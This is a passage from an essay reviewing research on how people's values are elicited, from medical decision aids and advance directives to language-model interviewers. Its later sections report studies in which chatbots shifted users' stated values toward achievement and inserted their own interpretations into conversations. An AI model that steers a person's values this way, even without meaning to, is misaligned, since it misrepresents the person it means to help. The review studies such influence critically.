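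One set of experiments compared several kinds of values clarification exercise, using an imagined choice between two operations for colon cancer. Rating scales and lists of pros and cons made people feel less conflicted but did not bring their choices closer to their stated values, while decision analysis did both. An exercise can evidently make people feel clearer without changing how well their choices fit their values, much as easy choices gave Hoeffler and Ariely's students misplaced confidence.

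*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest review from Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, and covers decision aids as a whole. It combines 209 trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. People who used an aid were 1.75 times as likely as those who received usual care to make a choice that matched their informed values (21 trials, confidence interval 1.44 to 2.13). They also scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests and 8 points lower on uncertainty about their own values.

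This effect looks far larger than Witteman and colleagues' 4 points, but the Cochrane reviewers compared a complete aid with usual care, while Witteman and colleagues tried to isolate the exercise's effect from that of the accompanying information. Much of the benefit of decision aids may therefore come from telling people the facts. The Cochrane reviewers rated the evidence on matching as moderate-certainty and the evidence on knowledge as high-certainty.

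### What a match can show

To judge whether a choice matches a patient's values, researchers need a record of those values, and they usually get it from ratings much like those in the exercise. The overlap is greater in decision analysis, where the program uses the ratings to recommend an option. The man with the bad knee rates three features, sees that medication fits his ratings best, and chooses it. His choice matches his stated values, but it would also have matched if he had rated a short recovery 2 and followed the program's advice to have the operation. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of decision analysis may reflect this similarity between the process and the outcome.

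The man's ratings could match his choice for several reasons. He may have had definite values and chosen accordingly. The exercise may have influenced both his ratings and his choice. Or he may have leaned towards medication from the start and rated the features to fit that preference, as the students did in Simon and colleagues' job-choice experiments. As in Ariely and colleagues' pricing experiments, answers can be consistent without reflecting values people already held.

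Trials that compared exercises better show how much stated values depend on the method. Pignone and colleagues studied men deciding whether to be screened for prostate cancer. Men who chose between hypothetical options were slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important feature, while men who rated and ranked the features gave it more importance. Neither exercise changed how many intended to be screened. If researchers had used the men's answers as the standard, the exercise could therefore have changed how many men they judged to be choosing in line with their values. In two trials about colon cancer screening, the exercise also affected which feature people called most important but not whether they intended to be screened.

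These results show a failure of procedure invariance in decisions that patients really face. A defender of fallible discovery could say that the screening intentions reflect a stable value that the exercises measured badly. But the intentions could also reflect something simpler, such as a habit of accepting whatever tests a doctor offers.

Some outcomes, such as regret and the treatment patients go on to have, don't depend on the ratings at all. In one of the trials, an exercise reduced regret, but only after people had lived with their decision for a year. The Cochrane reviewers, who combined 22 trials of whole decision aids, found no difference in regret. Kennedy and colleagues studied 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding and found that those who discussed what mattered to them were less likely to have the more invasive treatment and were more satisfied, while information alone did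 not affect treatment choices. The discussion clearly changed what the women did, and their satisfaction is some evidence that the change was for the better, though people can be satisfied with either of two opposite choices.

A stronger test would measure patients' values by a different method before the exercise, and again some months after the decision. If exercises help people discover their values, people who did one should choose more in line with the earlier measure than people who did not. None of the main findings that Witteman and colleagues list for their trials comes from such a test. They do ask for research on whether measuring the match between values and choices could itself bias people's decisions.

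### Advance directives with a box already ticked

The choice between living longer and dying more comfortably should rest on firm values, if any medical choice should. In an advance directive, a person records which care they would want if they became too ill to decide. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues tested how far these statements depend on the design of the form in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013).

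The researchers recruited 132 outpatients, mostly with lung cancer or other incurable lung disease, and randomly assigned each to one of three real, legally valid directives. All three offered the same options, but one had an X already marking the goal of relieving pain and suffering, another had an X marking the goal of extending life, and the standard form had no mark. Patients could cross out the marked option and initial another, and the nurse told them beforehand that they could choose whatever they liked.

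Of the patients who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort when it was already marked on the form, 61% on the standard form, and 43% when they had to cross out life extension first. The marks also influenced decisions about particular treatments. For example, 54% declined a feeding tube on the comfort form, compared with 26% on the life-extension form.

Demaree-Cotton's method for framing effects gives a rough estimate of how many patients the mark influenced. If the mark only moved people towards the marked option, about 43% would have chosen comfort on either form and 23% would not have chosen it on either, which leaves about a third whose answer depended on the form. Many patients therefore had a firm view. The estimate is imprecise because this analysis includes only 94 patients. When Halpern and colleagues counted everyone who had not returned a form as not choosing comfort, the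 gap between the two marked forms shrank from 34 percentage points to 19.

After the patients returned their forms, an investigator phoned them, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 asked to reconsider. One changed only the person who would decide on his behalf, and the other never sent in a new form. Two months later, satisfaction was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups.

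Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences about end-of-life care and are content to be guided. Patients may also have kept their answers because changing them was a nuisance, since a valid directive needed the signatures of two witnesses or a notary. But even if their endorsement was sincere, patients in the two groups with marked forms endorsed different goals at different rates only because the X was in a different place, and they were about equally satisfied. We therefore cannot infer from their endorsement what they would have wanted without the form.

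Later studies found the same effect. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), a larger trial by Halpern's group, included 515 seriously ill patients from 20 clinics. Among those who returned a valid form, 63.5% chose comfort when it was the default, 49.5% when there was no default and 37.5% when life extension was the default. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports similar results for Chinese cancer patients, although they leaned more towards extending life. When comfort was pre-selected, 32.6% kept it, twice the share who chose it on the comparable form with nothing selected.

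In the 2020 trial, however, the forms made no difference to the care patients received, the time they spent in hospital or where they died. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in a conference poster. They paired 1,706 participants as patients and spouses, and gave some of the "patients" a form with comfort care pre-selected. Both partners then imagined that the patient would die without treatment but had a reason to live longer, such as the birth of a grandchild. They were less confident in choices made on this form than on an ordinary one, and had 1.3 times the odds of overriding them. The difference appeared only when the patient had accepted the default. The participants seem to have treated an answer that took effort to give as better evidence of what the patient wanted. This was role play, though, so real families may act differently.

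### Do end-of-life wishes last?

An advance directive is useful only if the patient's wishes last until someone has to apply it. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, point out that policies promoting directives assume this. According to *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, a 2025 systematic review, earlier reviews supported the assumption, but their studies had questioned patients only twice, a short time apart. Researchers who asked more often and over longer periods found that both goals and preferences change. One explanation is projection bias, people's tendency to assume they will still want what they want now, even after their health and mood have changed.

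Skolarus, Lin and colleagues report in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* that these preferences were stable across the United States. Individuals' preferences could still have changed, because a national average stays the same if as many people move one way as the other.

Broad goals may last longer than choices about particular treatments. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail people with a median age of 84 rated six goals three times over 24 weeks. Between 68% and 89% rated goals such as comfort, independence and supporting those close to them as important, compared with 32% to 43% for living longer. But rating several goals as important doesn't show which one a person would put first when they conflict, as they often do in end-of-life decisions.

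In the trial reported in *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, seriously ill hospital patients who were encouraged to deliberate wanted life support about as often, across four scenarios, as those who were made to answer intuitively. The patients may already have had answers that deliberation confirmed. But the effect of a pre-marked X on similar patients suggests another explanation, that those who deliberated had little more basis for their answers than those who answered at once.

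### Awareness instead of a fixed statement

Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people often have only basic values from which to work out an answer. In *Value Awareness*, Fischhoff and Barnato (2019) apply this idea to end-of-life care. They object that advance directives and decision aids treat patients as rational actors who can rank all the possible outcomes and will pick the best option once they have the facts. Some patients cannot rank outcomes because they do not yet know what they want. Others do not wish to, because they hold something sacred and will not trade it, as when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, or because they would rather leave the decision to faith or family.

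They propose that clinicians aim instead for value awareness, which means helping patients be as rational "as they can and want to be". Patients should understand their options and the limits of that understanding, feel able to live with the decision, and know what part they want relatives and staff to play. For some decisions, such as whether to attempt resuscitation, an ordinary ranking of options may still be feasible.

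Fischhoff and Barnato describe a 75-year-old woman who has had a stroke and cannot speak or swallow safely. Her living will rules out a feeding tube if she is "terminally ill" or in a "permanent coma", but she is neither. On the third day, the hospital asks her daughter to decide about the tube. If the neurologist says that her mother "needs" one, the daughter will probably consent without considering what happens if her mother does not recover. Fischhoff and Barnato would rather have a trained clinician first talk with the daughter about which abilities her mother would not want to live without and how much treatment her mother would accept to live longer. The decision about the tube would follow from those answers.

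This approach fits the evidence that patients' wishes change, because it does not depend on a statement written years earlier. However, it is harder to test. Fischhoff and Barnato say the field has no accepted standard for telling whether a conversation has deepened a patient's understanding or biased it. They suspect that designers of decision aids may therefore prefer to leave patients to decide on their own. But leaving patients alone also affects their choices. Halpern and colleagues' standard form had no option marked in advance, yet it listed comfort first, and people tend to choose the option they see first.

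### AI tools for patients

Clinical researchers have so far used AI mostly to support these conversations, and seldom to hold them with patients. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, describes programs that find records of such conversations in medical notes or prompt staff to start one. In *A Large Language Model–Driven System for Advance Care Planning Training*, Tan, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that clinicians can practise with. For *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, researchers had the language model GPT-4 write conversations in several styles between a doctor and a patient with breast cancer. In one style, the doctor suggests which health-related values are worthier. No patients took part, but the experiment shows that a short instruction can determine whether such a system explores a patient's values or argues for some of them.

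*Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* is the plan for a randomised pilot study, only now beginning, in Hong Kong care homes, where older residents often leave end-of-life decisions to their children. The programme combines nurses' consultations with a chatbot to encourage relatives to plan ahead. The researchers planned to start recruiting in September 2026 and to publish results two years later. They will mainly measure whether the programme is workable, acceptable and likely to encourage planning. A relative who finishes it with a clear statement of the resident's wishes will count as a success on those measures, whether or not the resident would have put it that way.

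## How do AI systems elicit people's values?

The man with the bad knee could rate only the features the designers of his decision aid had thought of. A language model can write new questions during the conversation, based on what the person has just written. Since 2023, computer scientists have built several systems that do this. Most of these researchers want software that can act on a person's behalf or in line with human values, so they often judge a system by how well it predicts what people choose. Marta instead wants to understand herself. The same methods could help her, but they rely on their own assumptions about what a value is.

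### Interviews by a language model

People can find it hard to tell a computer what they want. Someone who says they enjoy tennis articles might mean tournament reports or advice on their serve, and may not think to say which. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, proposed having the model ask, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE).

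The researchers give GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a short description of the topic and the conversation so far, and instruct it to write the most informative question. The person replies in their own words, and GPT-4 writes the next question. The questions stop after five minutes. GPT-4 then reads the whole conversation and a new case, and estimates the probability that the person would say yes to it. The person judges the same case separately. If GPT-4 gives a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.8 if the person says yes and 0.2 if they say no.

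Li and colleagues tested AI elicitation with 388 people on three tasks: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like email addresses. Some people answered open questions, such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. Others answered yes-or-no questions or judged cases that GPT-4 invented. For comparison, another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences without being asked any questions.

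The interviews helped GPT-4 predict people's judgments on all three tasks. The improvement was statistically significant for the article task and the moral task about a loaf of bread, but for the email address task it was significant only when people had judged invented cases. The interviews also beat the written paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons that took speed into account. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on every task, although the study was too small to rule out chance on the moral task.

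People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. They also said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of, especially about bread and email addresses. People who wrote paragraphs tended to overestimate how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of their moral views at 5.4 before seeing the test cases and 4.8 afterwards. For articles, the rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9.

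One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people may not clearly or fully understand their own preferences. On the fallible discovery view, the participant already followed a rule but described it poorly. But the participant may have had no rule about university addresses until seeing one, and the experiment's results fit both explanations.

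The mathematics behind GATE assumes that the interview discovers existing preferences. It represents a person's preferences as a function that assigns an answer to every case, and the aim is to approximate that function with as little time and effort as possible. People judged the test cases only minutes after the interview, so accurate predictions do not confirm that the function existed beforehand. If GPT-4's questions had persuaded someone that stealing from a large company is fine, GPT-4 would have predicted that person's next answers very well.

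Li and colleagues checked whether the interviews had changed people's judgments. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and saw no systematic difference. This is some reassurance, but comparing shares would miss opposite changes that cancelled out, and each method and task had only about 20 to 30 people. The comparison group had also just spent several minutes putting their views into words, which can change how important people consider a value, as Maio and Olson found. The comparison included no group that judged the cases without first reflecting on them.

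### Choosing the most informative question

Some of the same researchers came to doubt that a language model chooses its questions well. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, found that GPT-4's open questions could be repetitive. One participant complained that the chatbot ignored much of what he wrote, "as though it had its own 'agenda'." Their system, called OPEN, uses a calculation to choose each question and leaves the wording to GPT-4. They tested it on news articles, and it works in five steps:

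1. GPT-4 lists ten topics that might affect which articles people choose, and ranks them by likely importance. The ten were politics, technology, health, business, sports, arts, travel, food, science and education.
2. The program creates a crowd of imaginary readers, each of whom gives every topic a different weight. The readers differ most on the topics that GPT-4 ranked highest.
3. The program considers every question that compares one pair of topics with another. With ten topics there are 990 of these. It picks the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most.
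4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into a readable question and invents an example article for each option.
5. When the person answers, the program gives more influence to the imaginary readers who would probably have answered the same way. It then returns to the third step.

The program measures uncertainty as entropy, written *H*. Entropy is zero when the program is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely, like a coin toss. The expected information gain of a question *q* is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

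EIG(*q*) = *H*(θ) − Σ *p*(*y* | *q*) × *H*(θ | *y*, *q*)

Here θ stands for the person's preferences and *y* for a possible answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a system of this kind is helping Marta. Its list contains only two possible priorities, loyalty first or achievement first, and it assigns each a probability of 0.5. It could ask whether she would turn down the job if it meant she could visit her mother only once a month. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.9 for someone who puts loyalty first and 0.2 for someone who puts achievement first.

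| | Loyalty first | Achievement first | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| After a "yes" | 82% | 18% | 0.68 bits |
| After a "no" | 11% | 89% | 0.50 bits |

The system's estimated probability of a yes is 55%, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. The average uncertainty after the answer is 0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50, or about 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.40 bits. A question that nearly everyone answers the same way provides much less information. If 99% of people who put loyalty first and 97% of those who put achievement first would say their mother matters to them, the expected gain from asking is about 0.004 bits.

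Handa and colleagues tested OPEN against several alternatives, with about 40 people in each condition. People answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN predicted these choices best, judged by how much and how quickly accuracy improved. GPT-4 made worse predictions than OPEN from answers to the same questions. Predictions were also worse when people saw only bare lists of topics and had to interpret the comparison themselves. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions were much more useful than comparisons, but OPEN's calculation cannot use free-text answers.

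The researchers also asked people to rank the ten topics, and these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had inferred. This may be partly because a ranking doesn't show how much more one topic matters than the next. But ranking topics and choosing articles may also draw on somewhat different considerations, as choosing between bets and pricing them did in earlier experiments.

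### The priority that is not on the list

GATE and OPEN both relied on GPT-4, and current models would probably write better questions. But better questions would not fix a weakness in the calculation, which can only move probability between possibilities on its list. After each answer, the system multiplies the probability of each possibility by the chance of getting that answer if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A possibility missing from the list has a probability of zero, and no answer can raise it.

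Suppose security matters most to Marta because she dreads starting again in a strange city. She would still say that she wouldn't take a job that kept her from visiting her mother. If she says yes to three questions like the one above, the system will put the probability that loyalty matters most to her at 99%, even though security does.

Asking whether she would take the job if her mother moved with her could have exposed the mistake. People who put loyalty first or achievement first would probably say yes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.95, respectively. With only those two priorities on the list, the expected information gain is less than 0.01 bits, so the system has almost no reason to ask. If security were on the list as an equally likely third priority, and people who put it first would say yes only 20% of the time, the expected gain would be about 0.41 bits.

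Handa and colleagues acknowledge that OPEN has a fixed list of features, and suggest that a later version could add more as its uncertainty grows. This might work when a person's answers fit nothing on the list. But each of Marta's answers makes the system more confident, so its uncertainty would not grow and it would never add a feature. An open question, which GATE allows, would at least let her write that she is frightened of moving.

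### Mistaking the effect of a question for a fact about the person

The calculation also assumes that the chance of each answer depends only on the person's preferences, not on earlier questions. Suppose the system first asks Marta the question about regret. With a parent's last years in mind, even someone who puts achievement first might say yes to the question about monthly visits 60% of the time, but the system still assumes 20%. If Marta says yes, the system treats part of the effect of its earlier question as evidence of her preferences, and raises the probability that she puts loyalty first from 50% to 82%, when the correct figure is 60%. It also calculates an information gain of 0.40 bits, when the real gain is about 0.09.

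Later systems plan their questions better but keep this assumption. OPEN looks only one question ahead, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, developed a method that searches many possible sequences of questions and answers. They use "construction" to mean that the program builds a model of preferences the person already has, not that people construct their preferences. They assume that the person answers according to an "intrinsic preference model" and that, given this model, each answer is independent of the others.

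Wang and colleagues argue that their method can cope with cognitive biases, because an answer that contradicts the person's real preferences makes those preferences look less likely without ruling them out. This helps when people make occasional random mistakes, but not when an early question pushes the next five answers the same way, because the method counts them as five separate pieces of evidence. The researchers tested the method in computational experiments on real and artificial data, which cannot show how the questions would affect a person.

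One remedy is for the system to repeat some questions later, after asking different ones. If Marta's answer depends on what came before, the system should give it less weight. The assumptions behind OPEN and the method of Wang and colleagues give no reason to do this, since under them a second answer to the same question mainly helps to average out random error.

### The same question on another day

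People's answers can also change between conversations. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the questions with the same people in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On average, people changed their answers to the controversial cases around 10% to 18% of the time. They changed more often on cases that they found difficult and took longer to answer.

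Keswani and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Moral Change or Noise?* with more than 400 people over three to five sessions, and found that about 6% to 20% of answers changed. They also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to different facts about the patients. For several participants, these estimates shifted significantly over time, and predictions based on earlier answers became less accurate.

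If someone's answers differ between two sessions 15% of the time, a system that perfectly recorded their answers in the first session would be wrong about 15% of their answers in the second. The GATE and OPEN experiments would not have detected this inconsistency, because participants made their final choices minutes after answering the questions.

At least four out of five answers stayed the same, so people's opinions on most cases seem fairly firm. But people usually want help with the hard cases. The title of the 2025 study refers to a problem that counting changed answers can't solve, which is working out why an answer changed. Someone who answers differently on Thursday may have been careless on Monday, or may have changed their mind after more thought. A system should ignore the first kind of change and respect the second.

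### Drafting a card and asking for agreement

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, interview people directly about their values as the first stage of a plan to train AI systems on values that the public endorses. Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs one that is open, but also wants a place where the two of them can talk closely. Only the second criterion is a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

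In the study, 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three difficult messages that a user might send to ChatGPT. A Christian girl says she is considering an abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6 used. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and a GPT-4 chatbot interviewed them about their answers.

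The chatbot was meant to find out what a person pays attention to when making choices of this kind. If someone replied with a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask for a story about a time when the person lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. It then checked that the things the person paid attention to mattered to them for their own sake, and GPT-4 drafted a "values card" with a title, a one-sentence summary and a few lines on what to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes until they were satisfied. Half of them finished within 15 minutes.

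The researchers print one conversation in full. A participant began by writing that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college and said she would have had an abortion. She said she had since matured in her faith and that the Bible now guides her. GPT-4 then drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", an instruction for ChatGPT to help users keep to their religious beliefs. One line of the card mentions feelings of loyalty and blessing, although she had used neither word.

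She answered "Yes exactly", but added that this applied only if the user is a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot explained that the card was about her personal values and asked whether she was satisfied with it. She said no. It asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, and she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians." It then thanked her and ended the interview without changing the card.

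Her objection is good evidence of a definite conviction, for the same reason that Marta's rejection of a word would have been. It appears in the conversation but not in the summary. The card also omits her original claim that abortion is wrong, because the researchers define such claims as ideological statements and look for a more personal value underneath. They see this as a strength, since people who disagree about abortion can often accept one another's cards. But she may well treat "life is sacred" as important in many situations, which would make it a value in Schwartz's sense.

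Of the participants, 97% arrived at a values card and 89.1% felt the process represented them well. Whether they felt the result expressed what they care about did not depend on how ideological their opening message was. When the researchers later showed people where their value stood among other participants' values, 89% thought its position was fair.

These figures are impressive, but the way people received their cards makes them harder to interpret. GPT-4 drafted a card for each person, but before showing it, the program searched for a similar card from an earlier participant. If it found a match, the person saw that card instead and said how well it represented them. In this way, 500 people ended up with 85 different values, and 95% felt that their card represented them well. People who shared a card may have shared a value, or the cards may have been general enough to suit many people,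 in which case agreeing with one is weak evidence of what is particular to the person. To find out, the researchers would have had to show some people a card that did not match their interview.

### A portrait from a month of conversation

A more recent study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), included a comparison of this kind. The researchers used a method they call the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT) to study how people judge an AI system's account of their values when nobody has asked about those values directly. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through their own contacts. The participants exchanged messages for about a month with a chatbot called Day, whose instructions were to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants wrote 159 messages each on average and spent more than three hours chatting.

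Participants also completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then spent about two hours with the researchers examining an AI system's analysis of their conversations. One display mapped the topics they had discussed and showed the messages behind each topic and the system's reasoning. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the map was accurate. Several noticed connections between parts of their lives that they hadn't seen before, and might well have called these discoveries.

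Next, participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how much each sounded like them. The system had written one from their chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one with no information about them, and one to represent the opposite of their values. If 0% means "not like me at all" and 100% "very much like me", the average ratings were 77%, 73%, 51% and 35%.

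The 51% is a warning, because participants found even an answer written for nobody in particular about half right. The system learned something from the chats, but a month of conversation gave it only a slight advantage over 19 questionnaire scores. The gap between the answer from the chats and its opposite was wide on questions that participants had written themselves, such as what love means to them. On whether community or individual freedom matters more, the opposite answer still scored 42%. One participant rated both answers highly because each expressed a side of his outlook. Marta could likewise have recognised herself in a summary that put her mother first or in one that put her work first.

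Finally, the system filled in Schwartz's questionnaire on each person's behalf. Its scores agreed moderately with people's own, but it tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. When participants compared charts of the two sets of scores without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Random choices would produce a result of 15 or more only about 2% of the time, so participants could probably tell which chart described them better. Yet 13 of the 20 finished the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues note that they measured how well people thought the system understood them, and that a persuasive explanation may have influenced this.

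Participants also saw that the portrait depended on what they had happened to discuss. One pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the system would base its impression only on that. Another noticed that it ranked technology and mathematics above subjects he had never mentioned. Day also offered its own interpretations during the chats, telling one participant that they were so good at reading what others want that they had "lost touch with" their own preferences. A system that later searches such a conversation for values will find themes that the chatbot helped introduce.

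### Where the system's choices enter

Even if a system never recommends an answer to Marta, it has to make several choices that affect the summary she reads. The first is which topics to ask about. For articles, GATE's prompt instructed GPT-4 to cover many interests instead of exploring a few in depth. An interviewer with that instruction would ask Marta about money, friends, health and work as well as her mother. One that followed up on her first reply would spend most of the conversation on whatever she happened to mention first.

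The system also decides which options Marta can choose from. OPEN makes people pick option A or option B, and Wang and colleagues also describe their method for people who always prefer one alternative to the other. A forced choice is easy to calculate with, but it hides when someone finds both options equally good or is torn between them. If the system asks Marta only about staying and going, it won't learn whether she would rather work remotely for half the week.

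After choosing a comparison, the system has to put it into words. In OPEN, a calculation selects pairs of topics, and GPT-4 turns them into invented articles. A reader may choose an article about politics and food because its headline is funny, but the program will record an interest in those topics. Similarly, Marta might answer differently if asked whether she would "leave her mother with a carer" than if asked whether she would "arrange daily care for her mother". The calculation treats these as the same question, so it would attribute any difference in her answers to Marta rather than to the wording.

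The system has more freedom in writing the summary than in asking any single question, since it selects, names and ranks what the person said. A person's agreement is a weak check on the summary, because people often accept and even defend answers they never gave. The map in Yun and colleagues' study offers a better check by showing the messages behind each topic. One participant could see why the system had drawn a conclusion and object that they had hardly discussed the subject. If Marta's summary had listed her own sentences under each claim, she would have found several under loyalty and none under the claim that professional growth could wait.

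Lastly, the system has to decide when to stop. GATE stops after five minutes, and the values-card interview stops when the chatbot can write a card that the person accepts. A system that calculates information gain could reasonably stop when no remaining question is expected to add much information. All these rules can end a conversation too early. By the time Marta says the summary is exactly right, a system that considers only two priorities may assign a 99% probability to her putting loyalty first, but it will not have asked whether she would go if her mother came too.

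## What happens to people's values when they talk to an AI?

The researchers who built these elicitation systems mostly wanted to know how well a system could predict people's answers. Others have tested whether the conversation changes the answers, by recording people's values or opinions before and after they talk to an AI system and comparing the change with that of people who did something else. In most of these experiments, the system argued for one side. Rahman and colleagues instructed their system not to take a side, so their experiment is the closest to a conversation like Marta's.

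### Advice for a stranger

Two hundred American adults, recruited online, did the same kind of task three times. Each time, they read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered 19 of the 57 items in the longer version of Schwartz's questionnaire. In a preliminary study with 100 people, scores from 19 items had agreed closely with scores from all 57.

One request came from someone choosing between a better-paid job in another city and the city where they and their partner wanted to live. Another came from an 18-year-old who hoped to become a personal trainer, but whose stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The last came from a 23-year-old who paid half his family's rent, did most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability, and had signed a lease on a home two hours away. The researchers chose these requests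 because each involves a conflict between a person's own plans and their ties to other people. They did not tell participants until the end that the study was about values.

In the second round, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. All three models were given the same instructions to act as a "thinking partner", never tell people what to recommend, and not argue for any values. The instructions named no values. Participants opened with a ready-made message asking what to consider, then typed freely. They could move on after sending five messages and had at most ten minutes. The other 50 participants read a fixed text of about 350 words on the same screen, which restated the considerations already in the request. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

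Schwartz sorts the values on his circle into four groups. Openness to change (such as self-direction) and self-enhancement (achievement and power) make up personal focus. Conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism) make up social focus. The experiment's main score was a person's centred average for personal focus minus their centred average for social focus, so a score above zero means personal values matter more to them than social ones.

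All four groups scored slightly below zero at the start. After the conversation, the three chat groups scored above zero. Their scores rose more than those of people who read the fixed text, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). These effects are small to moderate, about as large as those in the experiments without AI that tried to change people's values.

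Almost all of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by more than half a point compared with the readers. Centred scores for self-transcendence fell, but the raw ratings barely did. Participants gave higher ratings overall, and subtracting a higher average makes an unchanged rating look lower. They reported caring more about success and status, but not much less about other people.

If Marta's achievement score had risen by that much, it would have gone from +0.3 to about +0.85, still well below her +1.3 for benevolence. For someone whose two scores were only half a point apart, the same rise in the lower score would have reversed the ranking. People who ask for help with a decision may often have scores that close, since they would need less help if one side clearly mattered more to them.

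### How long the shift lasted

The chat groups' scores no longer differed reliably from the readers' by the end of the third round, about six minutes of work later. Rahman and colleagues compare the effect to a magnet deflecting a compass needle until someone takes the magnet away.

Between the second and third rounds, though, the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points while the readers' scores rose by 0.11, so about a third of the closing of the gap came from the readers. Perhaps three requests in a row from people with plans of their own moved everyone a little towards personal focus, and the conversation moved people there sooner. Across all four groups of values, each chat group's average profile was still about 60% as far from its starting point as it had been right after the conversation.

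If the conversation had helped people discover that success mattered more to them than they had realised, we would expect them to keep placing more weight on it than the readers did for longer than one task. The result fits better with Bardi and Goodwin's model, in which the effect of a passing cue soon fades. However, the third round also introduced a new person with a new problem, so the shift had to survive a change of subject as well as a few minutes' delay. It might have lasted longer if participants had kept thinking about the same dilemma, as Marta would.

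A short-lived shift in values can still matter. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values active while someone makes a judgment best predict it, and people often consult an AI system just before they decide. A system that draws up a person's value profile at the end of a conversation will also record the shift as if it were a lasting part of the person's values. The researchers suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, or again after a delay.

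### Borrowed words and favourable ratings

Participants wrote the advice themselves, with pasting disabled, but they used some of the model's language. The researchers compared each piece of advice with the messages its writer had received from the model. They also compared it with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma, as a baseline, because any two texts on the same topic will share some words. The advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its content words with the writer's own conversation than with the other one, and it was also closer in meaning. The longest matching sequence averaged about one and a half content words, so people picked up vocabulary and ideas rather than copying sentences.

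Marta adopted the word "loyalty" in much the same way. But the experiment gives no evidence that borrowing words caused the shift in values, because people who borrowed more did not shift more. Different people's advice did not become more alike either. Someone who read only the finished texts would probably not have noticed that the writers' priorities had moved, on average, in one direction.

Participants' opinions of the AI were no better at predicting how far they shifted. They rated all three models favourably, but their ratings on seven measures together accounted for only 7.5% of the differences in shift, which is no more than chance could produce. People who had read the fixed text rated the AI almost as highly as people who had talked to it.

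### What else could explain it

The chat groups spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round and the readers about 9, so some of the shift may come from extra thinking that writing alone would also have prompted. Maio and Olson's students changed their value ratings just by writing down reasons. The models could also raise new considerations, unlike the fixed text, so the effect might come from new content rather than the exchange itself. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their design estimates the effect of the whole interaction and cannot separate the back-and-forth from the time and effort it takes.

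They suspect the direction of the shift comes from the models' own leanings. When researchers give value questionnaires to language models, the answers tend to resemble those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, who give relatively more weight to autonomy and achievement. The three models moved people in almost exactly the same direction around Schwartz's circle, which is what we would expect if the models share a leaning. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not vary the models' leanings or include a human thinking partner. Asking "what is worth weighing?" may turn people's attention to gains and losses whether an AI or a human answers.

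All three requests also involved the same conflict, so the experiment cannot show what would happen to someone torn between honesty and kindness, for example. The participants were also advising strangers. Marta has decades of attachment to her mother, which should make her harder to influence than someone reading about a family on Reddit. But she might also talk for longer, disclose more and come back the next evening, which the researchers think could have a larger or more lasting effect.

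### Opinions on feminism

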